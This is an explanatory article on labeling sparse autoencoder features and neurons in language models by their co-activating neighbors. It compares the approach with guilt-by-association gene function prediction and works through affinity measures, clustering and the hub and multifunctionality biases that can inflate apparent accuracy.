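# Inferring the meaning of learned model features from their neighbors

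## Learned features, their neighbors and guilt by association

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Many of its methods break the network's internal state into thousands or millions of small units called features, then give each feature a label, a short description of what it means. Some features are easy to describe. For the others, researchers often infer the meaning from neighbors, the features that are active at the same time. Genomics researchers made the same inference about genes years earlier, under the name guilt by association, and have since learned a good deal about how it goes wrong.

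### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the activation of one neuron. Early work found individual neurons hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It proposes that polysemanticity results from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. On that view, the meaningful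 units are directions in the space of activation vectors, and a single neuron responds to many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find those directions. It approximates each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token. To get the strengths, the SAE applies a learned linear map to $\mathbf{x}$ and sets every negative result to zero. Training penalizes both the approximation error and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty leaves most strengths at exactly zero, which is what "sparse" means. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic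 model. The largest had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

This training does not assign meanings to features. The SAE gives each feature a number, such as 31,164,353, and a direction, and someone has to find out afterwards what the feature stands for.

Some researchers now doubt that finding features requires a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found one adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent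 of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. This measurement does not test whether each neuron has one job, so both findings can hold. A neuron with one job still needs a label, and its neighbors can help suggest one, just as they can for an SAE feature. "Feature" therefore usually means one unit of an SAE here, but sometimes a single neuron.

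### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually interpret a feature from examples. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. For feature 31,164,353, Templeton and colleagues found that essentially all of the strongest activations were on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

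Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. In the pipeline that *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, the model receives a small set of documents from across the feature's range of activation and writes a description of ten to twenty tokens. To test the description, researchers have the model use it alone to predict which tokens in other text the feature is active on, then compare the prediction with the real activations.

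*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) relays the good advice to treat such labels only as hypotheses. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labeled as third-person singular verbs that failed to activate on texts written to fit that label. It actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Other features respond to several distinct patterns, and *SAGE* (2025) notes that a description written in a single pass tends to miss them.

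It is hard to say how many features end up with a good label, because there are no known correct labels to check against. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts each sort about a hundred features of one SAE for the open model Gemma-2-9b by hand, then used a classifier to extend those judgments to all 16,384. This put 45 to 51 percent of the features in the well-explained category and 43 to 46 percent in a category for features whose activating texts show no coherent pattern. Both shares are rough. Against a reference set of 233 features, which leaned toward hard cases, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Among the features the experts sorted by hand, only 18 to 24 percent had no pattern, though these were not a random sample either. Even at 18 percent, thousands of features in this modest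 SAE would lack a trustworthy label.

When a feature's top texts look like a jumble, the other features active alongside it may still offer clues to its meaning, and recording them takes little extra work. Clarke, in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, found that SAE features in GPT2-Small, an early language model, are active together in clusters, and that these clusters map out interpretable regions of the activation space. But most of those features were also interpretable on their own, and the clusters became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. Neighbors may therefore help least in very large SAEs, which have the most unlabeled features.

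### Guilt by association

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, state the principle that linked genes are more likely to share a function. They explain that applying it requires a labeling scheme, a network of associations, and an algorithm that assigns labels based on the network. All three have counterparts for learned features.

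| | Genes | Learned features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | A gene | An SAE feature or a neuron |
| Link between units | Their proteins bind each other, or the two genes are active in the same samples | The two are active in the same text, have similar directions, or one affects the other |
| Label | An entry in the Gene Ontology (GO), the standard catalogue of gene functions | A short description by a person or a language model |
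| Inference | Linked genes tend to share a function | Linked features tend to share a meaning |

The largest difference, which the label row does not show, is that learned features have no outside reference for checking predictions. In genomics, the Gene Ontology exists independently of any one network, and laboratory work can confirm a predicted function. Gillis and Pavlidis warn that, even with such a reference, a correct prediction does not prove that the method works for the assumed reason. They traced most of the apparent success in genomics to genes that already had many functions.

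The simplest algorithm is neighbor voting. In an early version, which *Going the Distance for Protein Function Prediction* credits to Schwikowski and colleagues, each neighbor of a protein votes for its own annotations and the majority wins. A graded version gives every unit a score for every function:

$$s_i(F) = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(F)}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The sums run over the neighbors $j$ of unit $i$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$, and $y_j(F)$ is 1 if neighbor $j$ has function $F$ and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of $i$'s neighbors that have $F$, weighted by link strength.

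If an unlabeled feature has five neighbors, all linked to it equally strongly, and three of them are labeled "chemistry", its chemistry score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the links to the other two neighbors were twice as strong, the score would fall to 3/7, or about 0.43. An unlabeled neighbor counts as zero, just like a neighbor with a different label. A score of 0.6 does not mean there is a 60 percent probability that the feature is about chemistry, because if 60 percent of all features in the network carried that label, five neighbors drawn at random would also give 0.6 on average.

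The rule is crude, but it performs well compared with other methods. Gillis and Pavlidis used a form of it in *“Guilt by Association” Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule* (2012) and reported performance comparable to the best algorithms. *State of the interactomes* (2024), a broad evaluation of molecular networks, still relied on it.

### Checking the predictions

Researchers use cross-validation to test whether the votes carry information. They hide some known labels and check whether the network recovers them. With twenty known chemistry features and five rounds, they remove the labels from a different four in each round, compute every feature's score from the remaining sixteen, and note how high the hidden four rank.

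The usual summary of the ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random true member scores above a random non-member. Suppose one round hides two chemistry features, which score 0.6 and 0.3 in the votes, while three features from other fields score 0.4, 0.2 and 0. There are six pairs of one member and one non-member. The member at 0.6 scores above all three non-members, and the member at 0.3 scores above all but the one at 0.4. The member scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

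O'Meara, Ballouz and colleagues (2016) write in *Ligand Similarity Complements Sequence, Physical Interaction, and Co-Expression for Gene Function Prediction* that, as a rule of thumb, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, 0.7 is usually considered good, and 0.9 is rare on any problem. Across 790 GO functions, their network of genes active in the same samples averaged 0.62, and their network of proteins that bind each other, directly or through intermediaries, averaged 0.68. A score of 0.68 means that a gene with the function outranks one without it about two times in three.

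When a function is rare, the list of candidates can be poor despite a high AUC. Suppose 50 of 16,384 features concern chemistry and the AUC is 0.9. On average, a tenth of the non-chemistry features, more than 1,600, rank above a given chemistry feature. *State of the interactomes* reports a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked candidates are correct.

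### Shared topic, shared function and borrowed labels

If the chemistry votes pass this check, a researcher might conclude that neighboring features share a topic, that they have the same function in the model, or that an unlabeled feature can be given its neighbors' label. These are separate claims, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

Shared topic, the mildest of them, means that neighbors are active on the same subject matter. Where links record co-activation (two features active on the same token or stretch of text), this is close to true by construction, because features active in the same passages are active on the same topics.

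Shared function concerns what the features do to the model's output. Bricken and colleagues want a good set of features to have both an interpretable account of when each feature is active and downstream effects consistent with that account. Templeton and colleagues likewise treat a feature's specificity and its influence on behavior as separate things to establish. A feature's effect on the output can differ from what its activations suggest. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. If neighbors were judged by topic, this neuron's would presumably be features for computer security and for scripture, and a reader could not infer from either group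 that the neuron supplies a name.

Label transfer is the main question because researchers want to use it when a feature's own texts don't make its meaning clear. It is also the most demanding of the three, since it concerns one particular unit. The feature with a chemistry score of 0.6 might be about chemistry, or it might be a feature for subscript numerals, which are common in chemical formulas. If it is a feature for numerals, the transferred label is wrong even though the neighbors' labels are right and the feature shares their topic.

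Kim and colleagues found two features with similar directions for which transferring a label from one to the other would fail badly. Feature 13256 is active on the word "state", and its label describes it correctly. Feature 13143 is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". If feature 13143 were given feature 13256's label, it would be described by the one such word it seems to exclude.

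Cross-validation cannot rule out such errors, because it tests only features that someone was able to label. Features that can't be labeled in the usual way may differ from labeled ones in ways that also make their neighbors less informative.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, explicitly tested guilt by association on unlabeled features. The SAEs came from Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and the labels came from the Gene Ontology and four other databases. Between 41 and 55 percent of the features had no annotation. The paper grouped features that tend to be active together into modules, and 95 to 98.5 percent of the unannotated features shared a module with annotated ones. Kendiukhov takes this only as evidence that most of the unannotated features are not random noise, noting that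 features may be active together because of shared statistical properties and that no experiment perturbed them to check. The size of the modules also weakens the test. In the model's first layer, six modules hold nearly all of the 4,608 features, and more than half of those features have annotations, an average of about 450 per module. An unannotated feature would therefore almost inevitably share a module with annotated ones, and its membership could suggest at most a label as broad as "metabolism".

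## How networks of co-activating features are built and read

Building modules like Kendiukhov's requires deciding when a feature counts as active, how close together two activations must be to count as co-occurring, how to turn counts into link strengths, which links to keep, and how to group the features. Published networks differ at almost every step, and the same feature can have different neighbors under different choices.

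### Thresholds and windows

The simplest rule is to call a feature active wherever its strength is above zero. Many researchers use a higher threshold to exclude faint activations. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) requires a strength above 1. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) argues against any fixed number, because one feature might never reach it while another nearly always does. It instead requires 20 percent of the feature's own maximum. But that maximum comes from a single token, so one unusually strong activation can make a feature look rare. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) sets each feature's threshold from the distribution of its scores over many sentences, which should reduce the effect of outliers.

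Whether two features count as co-active depends on the size of the text window. Balcells and colleagues count them only if they are active on the same token, while Li and colleagues count them if both are active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. The wider window can link features that respond to different words in the same kind of document, such as a feature for Python's import statements and one for closing brackets.

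Counting co-activation by block instead of by token also raises firing rates. If a feature is active on 0.1 percent of tokens, scattered at random, it appears in about 23 percent of 256-token blocks. At 1 percent of tokens, it appears in about 92 percent. Real activations come in bursts, which lowers these figures, but common features still appear in a large share of blocks and so co-occur with almost every other feature.

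Winnicki and colleagues show how much the size of the window can affect the network. They recorded which features were active in each sentence of a biology textbook, then counted a feature as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was active in any sentence there. With sentences as the window, 87 percent of the total link weight was between features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. The share was 81 percent with paragraphs, 57.5 percent with subchapters and 23 percent with whole chapters. A feature needs to be active in just one sentence to count as present in a chapter, so many features probably co-occur at that scale because their topics are each mentioned in passing.

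### From counts to link strengths

Once the threshold and window are fixed, a program counts the windows in which each pair of features is active together. These raw counts favor common features. Suppose there are 10,000 windows. Feature A is active in 2,000 of them, and features B and C are active in 100 each. A and B are active together in 24 windows, and B and C in 12. By raw count, A is B's closest neighbor.

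But A is active in a fifth of all blocks, so it would be active in about 20 of B's 100 blocks even if the two were unrelated. In general, if features $i$ and $j$ are active in $n_i$ and $n_j$ of $N$ blocks, the number they are expected to share by chance is $n_i n_j / N$. For B and C this is 1, so they appear together 12 times as often as expected, while A and B appear together only 1.2 times as often as expected.

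An affinity measure turns the counts into a link strength. One popular choice, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of blocks where both features are active, $n_{ij}$, by the number where at least one is:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether each feature is active in a block:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i n_j (N - n_i)(N - n_j)}}$$

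The numerator is zero when the features overlap exactly as often as chance predicts, positive when they overlap more, and negative when they overlap less. For A and B, phi is 40,000 divided by about 3,980,000, or 0.01. For B and C, it is 110,000 divided by 990,000, or 0.11.

| Pair | Blocks together | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Overlap coefficient | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
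| A and B | 24 | 20 | 0.012 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 12 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| A and B, if B is never active without A | 100 | 20 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared blocks by the count of the rarer feature. Like the raw count, it wrongly ranks A as closer to B than C is. Li and colleagues also tried the Dice coefficient, which always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, and the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of blocks where both features are active or both are inactive. Simple matching works poorly for rare features. It gives B and C a score of 0.98, but it would also give 0.98 if they were never active together.

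Jaccard ranks the two pairs correctly in this example, but it doesn't correct for chance. Ecologists have the same problem when they ask which species live in the same places. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) shows that Jaccard, Dice and the overlap coefficient (which it calls Simpson) all depend on how common the items are, and proposes an index that does not. A follow-up, *CooccurrenceAffinity*, notes that a Jaccard value of 0.6 can indicate either a strong positive or a strong negative association. Two features that are each active in 80 percent of blocks must overlap in at least 60 percent, so their Jaccard value is 0.6 even when they overlap as little as possible. For two features that are each active in 1 percent of blocks, 0.6 would indicate an extremely strong positive association.

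A low Jaccard value can also mislead. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a value below 0.1 as a sign that a feature in one SAE has no counterpart in another, but cautions that rare features inflate the count of unmatched features, because small random sets of tokens seldom overlap that much.

Phi corrects for chance overlap, but it can mislead when there is little data. Two features that are each active in only one block have a phi of 1 if it happens to be the same block. With larger counts, multiplying phi by the square root of the number of blocks gives roughly how many standard deviations the pair lies from chance, provided the blocks are independent. This is 1 for A and B and 11 for B and C. With enough text, even a very weak link can be statistically significant. If the researcher had 200,000 blocks and phi for A and B stayed at 0.01, the link would be about 4.5 standard deviations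 from chance.

### When one feature is a special case of another

Phi can also hide a real relation. Suppose A is a general feature for chemistry and B is a feature for the periodic table that is never active without A. They then share all 100 of B's blocks, as in the last row of the table, and phi is still only 0.20. It cannot go higher, because A is active in 1,900 blocks where B is not. If the more common feature has firing rate $p_i$ and the rarer one $p_j$, the ceiling is

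$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_j(1-p_i)}{p_i(1-p_j)}}$$

With rates of 20 percent and 1 percent, this gives 0.20. A researcher who keeps only links above 0.25 would drop the link between B and the general feature that always accompanies it. Jaccard does worse here because it gives this pair 0.050, lower than the 0.064 for B and C, which share only 12 blocks.

Directional measures handle such pairs better. Balcells and colleagues calculate an earlier feature's necessity, which is how often it is active when a later feature is, and its sufficiency, which is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is. If B were the later feature, A's necessity would be 1.00 and its sufficiency 0.05, meaning that A is always active when B is but usually active without it. In GPT-2, they found a feature for Estonia that was almost never active unless two features in the previous layer were also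 active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. But these measures don't correct for chance. In the original example, A is active in 24 percent of B's blocks, which means little when A is active in 20 percent of all blocks.

No choice of measure helps if the general feature is inactive where the specific one is active, a problem researchers call absorption. *Broken Latents* reproduces it with artificial data in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. The SAE learned a unit for the parent that was active only when the child was absent. Two such units would never be active on the same token, so their phi would be negative even though one concept includes the other. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that absorption systematically damages hierarchies in SAEs trained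 on visual data. In a milder form of absorption, the parent gradually weakens as the child gets stronger. For text, a wider window may recover some of these links, because the parent can be active elsewhere in the same block.

### Pruning, clustering and naming

Most pairs of features are weakly related or unrelated. Balcells and colleagues studied 24,576 features in each layer of GPT-2 Small, which gives more than six billion pairs across adjacent layers. Even after 10 million tokens, 86 percent of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 had ten or fewer co-activations. They warn that correlations based on so few co-activations may be spurious, and they set every similarity below 0.1 to zero.

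Winnicki and colleagues instead keep the strongest few neighbors of each feature. A fixed cutoff leaves some features with no neighbors, but this method gives nearly every feature some, even if none of them is close. The resulting graph is tidier but riskier for inferring labels, because a feature that isn't really related to any other will still appear to be.

Negative links, which connect features that tend not to activate together, are usually left out at this stage. *ISBC* (2026) builds a small network from yes-or-no units extracted from text embeddings. It finds communities using 43 positive links and adds the 77 negative ones only afterwards. Negative links may be informative about what features mean, but they don't affect the grouping in a network like this.

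Researchers then divide the network into clusters. Li and colleagues use spectral clustering, which requires choosing the number of clusters in advance. Balcells and colleagues use Louvain and Leiden, two algorithms that look for clusters whose internal links are stronger than the members' total link weights would predict. Both determine the number of clusters from the network and a resolution setting. In *ISBC*, the same network had two clusters at a resolution of 0.5, three from 0.75 to 1.25, and four at 1.5 and 2. Other methods change the links before clustering. *Preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, for example, looks for features that remain related after accounting for other features.

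Finally, someone has to interpret each cluster, usually from its members' labels or top tokens. A cluster can have more than one meaning, as in the GPT-2 network, where one community combined features for the names "Allen" and "Adams". Clarke (2024), in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, describes clusters that together represent the days of the week or a position in a URL, and reports that only some of these make sense one feature at a time. Elsewhere, Clarke gives a more favorable summary, in which the features are largely interpretable on their own. If a cluster makes sense only as a whole, its name is a poor label for any one member.

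### Lobes in Gemma-2-2b

Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active together also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, and recorded the activations of the roughly 16,000 features of an SAE at layer 12. They used at most four blocks of text from each document. They clustered the features by co-activation alone and called the clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain.

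With two lobes, one was most active on code and math and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues named the lobes by running 10,000 documents through the model, noting which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block, and tallying the results by document type. The code and math lobe appeared with all five affinity measures.

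They compared the lobes with the features' directions in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by the similarity of their directions and measured how well these clusters agreed with the lobes, using a score that corrects for chance. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features it had not seen. Phi gave the best match on both tests. For comparison, they shuffled the cluster labels in the first test and replaced the directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 standard deviations above the comparison in the first test and 74 in the second.

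This rules out the possibility that lobes and directions are unrelated. The figures of 954 and 74 do not measure how strong the relation is, though, because shuffled results vary very little when there are thousands of features. The agreement score and the classifier's accuracy measure that better.

Comparison with the nulls also doesn't establish why co-activation and direction are related. Shuffling the labels keeps the size of each cluster but breaks every connection between a feature's cluster and its other properties, including its firing rate, the kind of token it responds to and the documents it appears in. Random directions break the same connections. Any property that influences both co-activation and direction could therefore produce a large gap between the real result and the null.

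Firing rate may explain part of the match between lobes and directions. Two features with very different rates cannot have a high phi, so clustering by phi may partly sort features by rate. Direction also seems to vary with rate. When Li and colleagues sorted the features of another SAE from the same layer by frequency, the last third pointed more toward the directions in which the model's activations vary most. They did not test whether firing rate alone predicts a feature's lobe, or whether the match between lobes and directions holds among features with similar rates. Rate is unlikely to explain the whole match, because it would not by itself explain why the features in one lobe tend to fire on code and math. But the published tests don't show how much of the match it accounts for.

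The lobes average more than 5,000 features each, which makes them even coarser than Kendiukhov's modules for labeling a single feature. Li and colleagues also compared individual features and found that pairs with similar directions had higher phi than random pairs, though the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12. This result is more relevant to neighbors, but it is evidence only that similarity in direction agrees with co-activation, and neither has been checked against what the features mean.

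### Wrong labels in GPT-2

Balcells and colleagues checked some labels. Their network links each feature in GPT-2 Small to features in the next layer, and many of the strongest links join essentially the same feature in two layers. One feature for panic appears in six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between each layer's version and the next. Its automatically written labels vary from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis".

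Because such features should have the same meaning, a disagreement between their labels suggests that at least one is wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled one feature in layer 0 as words related to padding or cushioning, while its neighbor in layer 1 had a label about objects with flat surfaces, although the two had a correlation of 0.99. The top tokens of the layer 0 feature were just "pad" and "pads". Another feature had a label about a geographical location, but its neighbor's label was about the letters "ria", and the tokens showed that the neighbor's label was correct.

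This is a good use of neighbors, but it is narrower than guilt by association. All three published examples have correlations above 0.99, so the neighbors are near-copies rather than just related features. When the labels disagreed, the researchers still had to read the tokens to find out which one was wrong. Many features also have no near-copy to compare with. At a correlation cutoff of 0.95, more than half of the features in a layer had no match in the adjacent layer, rising to about 80 percent in later layers.

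Below that level, the labels of linked features are often hard to reconcile. In one pair with a correlation of 0.76, one feature is labeled as technical jargon and the other as musical instruments and genres. In another, at 0.66, one is labeled as military and government operations and the other as the Montreal Canadiens hockey team. The labels could be wrong, since the paper warns that GPT-3.5's labels are often inaccurate, or a moderate correlation may not imply a shared meaning.

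Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the links were causal. They chose pairs of features at different levels of similarity, set the earlier feature to zero during a run of the model, and measured how much the later feature changed. On average, the change was larger for more similar pairs, but the relation was weak, and weakest for Jaccard similarity. They conclude that their links often reflect a causal relationship but are primarily correlational. Ablating one feature at a time can also miss real causes. If two earlier features can each activate a later one, the later feature still activates when only one of them is removed, so neither appears to matter.

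Such a test is possible because one feature comes before the other. Li and colleagues' features all belong to the same layer, where removing one cannot change another on the same token. A link between them can at most mean that they share causes or effects.

### A knowledge graph from a biology textbook

More recent work tries to tailor these networks to a particular subject. Winnicki and colleagues looked for features specific to biology in SAEs for two adjacent layers of a Gemma model. They shortlisted 30,000 features by comparing activations on the biology textbook with those on world history and geology textbooks. An automated review then kept the features whose described concept was visible in the text, belonged to biology and was distinctive. Filtering before building the network makes sense because punctuation and formatting features are active everywhere and would otherwise link unrelated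 topics.

The resulting network follows the book's structure well. On maps of the network, the chapters on inheritance and the respiratory system occupy different regions, and the subchapters on the respiratory system have separate peaks within one region. Winnicki and colleagues treat this match as an external test because the graph was not built to reproduce chapters.

The test is not fully independent of how the features were selected. One criterion for the shortlist was whether a feature is concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, and the review also used chapter titles and context, as the paper acknowledges. The features that passed were therefore more likely to separate the chapters before anyone drew a link. The paper reports no null model with shuffled co-activations, which would show how much structure the selection produces without the real links. The decline from sentences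 to chapters shows that the links matter, because the window changes while the set of features stays the same, but it doesn't show how much of the 87 percent comes from the selection.

The paper's most useful idea for label transfer is to label the links as well as the features. For each link, a program collects sentences in which both features are active and sentences in which only one is, then proposes a short description of the relation. One link joined a feature labeled "yellow" to one for national parks, and the sentences that activated both were mostly about Yellowstone. A neighbor vote would treat this link as evidence that the "yellow" feature is about parks, but someone who reads those sentences can see that the link reflects only one of the word's uses.

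In the same study, Winnicki and colleagues build a second network between the two layers using a transcoder, a sparse neural network that approximates how one layer's activations become the next layer's. This second network comes closer to a mechanism than co-activation does, but they do not claim that it gives the model's unique causal structure.

### Token graphs and simpler clusterings

A network can also describe a single feature. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) built a separate graph for each of 2,048 features in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Each graph's nodes are the 30 tokens most common near the feature's strong activations, and its links join tokens that occur near each other there at least three times. The paper used a variant of the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, which repeatedly updates each node using its neighbors, to compare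 the graphs, and sorted the features into ten clusters.

The clusters were judged by purity, the share of features whose type matches the most common type in their cluster. The types were simple, such as mostly symbols or mostly letters. The token graphs scored 0.760, and clustering by direction scored 0.754. A plain histogram of each feature's top tokens, with no graph, scored 0.854.

A clustering scores 0.754 for purity whenever symbols are the most common type in every cluster, because about 75.4 percent of the features are of that type. A grouping made with no information about type can therefore reach this score, and the token graphs improved on it by 0.006, or about 12 features. Across twelve reasonable ways of building the graphs, their purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812, so the choice of settings made a far larger difference.

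Clustering by graph produced one cluster made up mostly of letter-based features, which clustering by direction did not. That cluster disappeared when the researchers removed the links, so the links carried some information. But only 52 percent of its members were letter-based, and the histogram did better here too, at 75 percent. Randomly shuffling the node labels slightly improved overall purity, from 0.757 to 0.768 averaged over ten runs, so the particular label on each node contributed little.

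The comparison gives the histogram an advantage, because the researchers assigned each feature's type from the same top tokens that the histogram counts. A test based on meaning might give a different result. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts, but the counts alone did better on the one outcome they measured.

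## How hub genes inflate predictions of gene function

Gillis and Pavlidis showed that a single list of genes, ranked by how many functions each gene already has, predicts gene function surprisingly well, although it contains no information about which genes are linked. This baseline is even simpler than the token counts that beat Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues' graphs. They also showed that gene networks roughly reproduce the ranking, because genes with many functions tend to have many links. Much of what looks like guilt by association therefore comes from assigning every function to the same well-connected genes.

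### One list for every function

Suppose there are six genes, G1 to G6, and three functions, F1 to F3. G1 has all three functions, G2 has F1 and F2, G3 has only F3, and the other genes have none. Ranking the genes by number of functions puts G1 first, G2 second and G3 third, with the rest tied for last. A forecaster could submit this same ranking for every function, without considering which function is being predicted.

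| Function | Members | Non-members | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | G1, G2 | G3, G4, G5, G6 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| F2 | G1, G2 | G3, G4, G5, G6 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| F3 | G1, G3 | G2, G4, G5, G6 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |

The only mistake is that G2 ranks above G3 for F3. The mean AUC is 0.96, even though the forecaster used no network and gave the same answer three times.

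Gillis and Pavlidis use a weighted version of this count, which they call multifunctionality. If $n_i$ of the $N$ genes have function $F_i$, the score of gene $g$ is

$$m_g = \sum_{i:\,g \in F_i} \frac{1}{n_i\,(N-n_i)}$$

In the example, every function has two members and four non-members, so each membership adds 1/8 to a gene's score. G1 scores 3/8, G2 scores 2/8, G3 scores 1/8 and the others score 0. With real annotations, the weights differ a lot. Among the 15,439 human genes in the study, membership in a group of 20 genes adds about 47 times as much as membership in a group of 1,000.

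With these weights, ranking genes by score gives the highest mean AUC of any fixed list. Function $F_i$ has $n_i(N-n_i)$ pairs of a member and a non-member, so each correctly ordered pair adds $1/(n_i(N-n_i))$ to its AUC. Placing gene $a$ above gene $b$ adds that amount for every function that $a$ has and $b$ lacks, while the opposite order adds it for every function that $b$ has and $a$ lacks. Functions that both genes have, or that neither has, make no difference. The advantage in total AUC of putting $a$ first is therefore $m_a - m_b$, which is positive whenever $a$ has the higher score.

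On real human annotations, this one list reached a mean AUC of 0.90 across GO functions with 20 to 1,000 genes, which would be a rare success on any problem by O'Meara and colleagues' rule of thumb. The result is circular because the list comes from the same annotations it "predicts". Gillis and Pavlidis don't propose the list as a method, but use it to show how a high score can arise without knowledge specific to any function. If some property of a dataset puts genes in a similar order, ranking by that property will also score above 0.5 on many functions. An algorithm that exploits the property will appear to have learned something about each function separately.

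Predictions of this kind are often true. The top of the list includes genes that most biologists would recognize as central, such as the one for tumor necrosis factor, and a gene with a hundred known functions is more likely to have another than a gene with only one. Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, object that such predictions are generic. A gene predicted to have a role in muscle development may also have a role in twenty other processes, so a biologist studying muscle learns little from the prediction.

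### How degree stands in for multifunctionality

A network algorithm doesn't receive the list, but it can recover part of it from node degree, the number of partners a gene has in the network. Gillis and Pavlidis compared each gene's degree in a human coexpression network, which links genes that are active in the same samples, with its number of GO functions. The rank correlation was only 0.28, but it held across the whole range of degrees, not just among hubs. Using a single ranking of genes by degree to predict every function still gave a mean AUC of 0.58, and the AUC exceeded 0.70 for many functions.

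Degree was more informative in a network of 74,932 interactions between human proteins. Degree alone scored 0.63, while GeneMANIA, a leading algorithm that uses the links themselves, scored 0.70. Since chance is 0.50, degree alone achieved about two-thirds of GeneMANIA's margin over chance (0.13 of 0.20). The table shows the same calculation for KEGG, a database of biological pathways, and for another coexpression network.

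| Network and target | GeneMANIA | Degree alone | Degree's share of the margin over chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein interactions, GO | 0.70 | 0.63 | 65% |
| Protein interactions, KEGG | 0.73 | 0.65 | 65% |
| Coexpression, GO | 0.59 | 0.54 | 44% |
| Coexpression, KEGG | 0.63 | 0.56 | 46% |

These shares agree with the paper's own estimate that degree accounts for about half to two-thirds of performance in human data. The shares are rough, because AUC margins don't divide neatly into causes, and degree and the links could each predict the same function.

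On protein interactions, GeneMANIA tended to do well on the GO functions that degree alone already predicted well. Its AUC for a function had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUC from degree alone. When Gillis and Pavlidis ran GeneMANIA on coexpression instead, it did well on largely different functions. The functions it predicted well from both networks tended to be those whose genes had high degree in both. Across 47 human coexpression datasets, the mean AUC of degree alone had a correlation of 0.96 with how closely the degree ranking matched multifunctionality.

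Neighbor voting divides a gene's score by the total weight of its links, but this doesn't remove a hub's advantage in AUC, which depends on the order of the scores. Suppose 1 percent of genes have some function and all links are random. A gene with 5 neighbors has about a 5 percent chance that any of them has the function, so its score is usually zero. A hub with 200 neighbors has about an 87 percent chance, and its score is usually close to 0.01. Both genes score 0.01 on average, but the hub ranks higher about 82 percent of the time.

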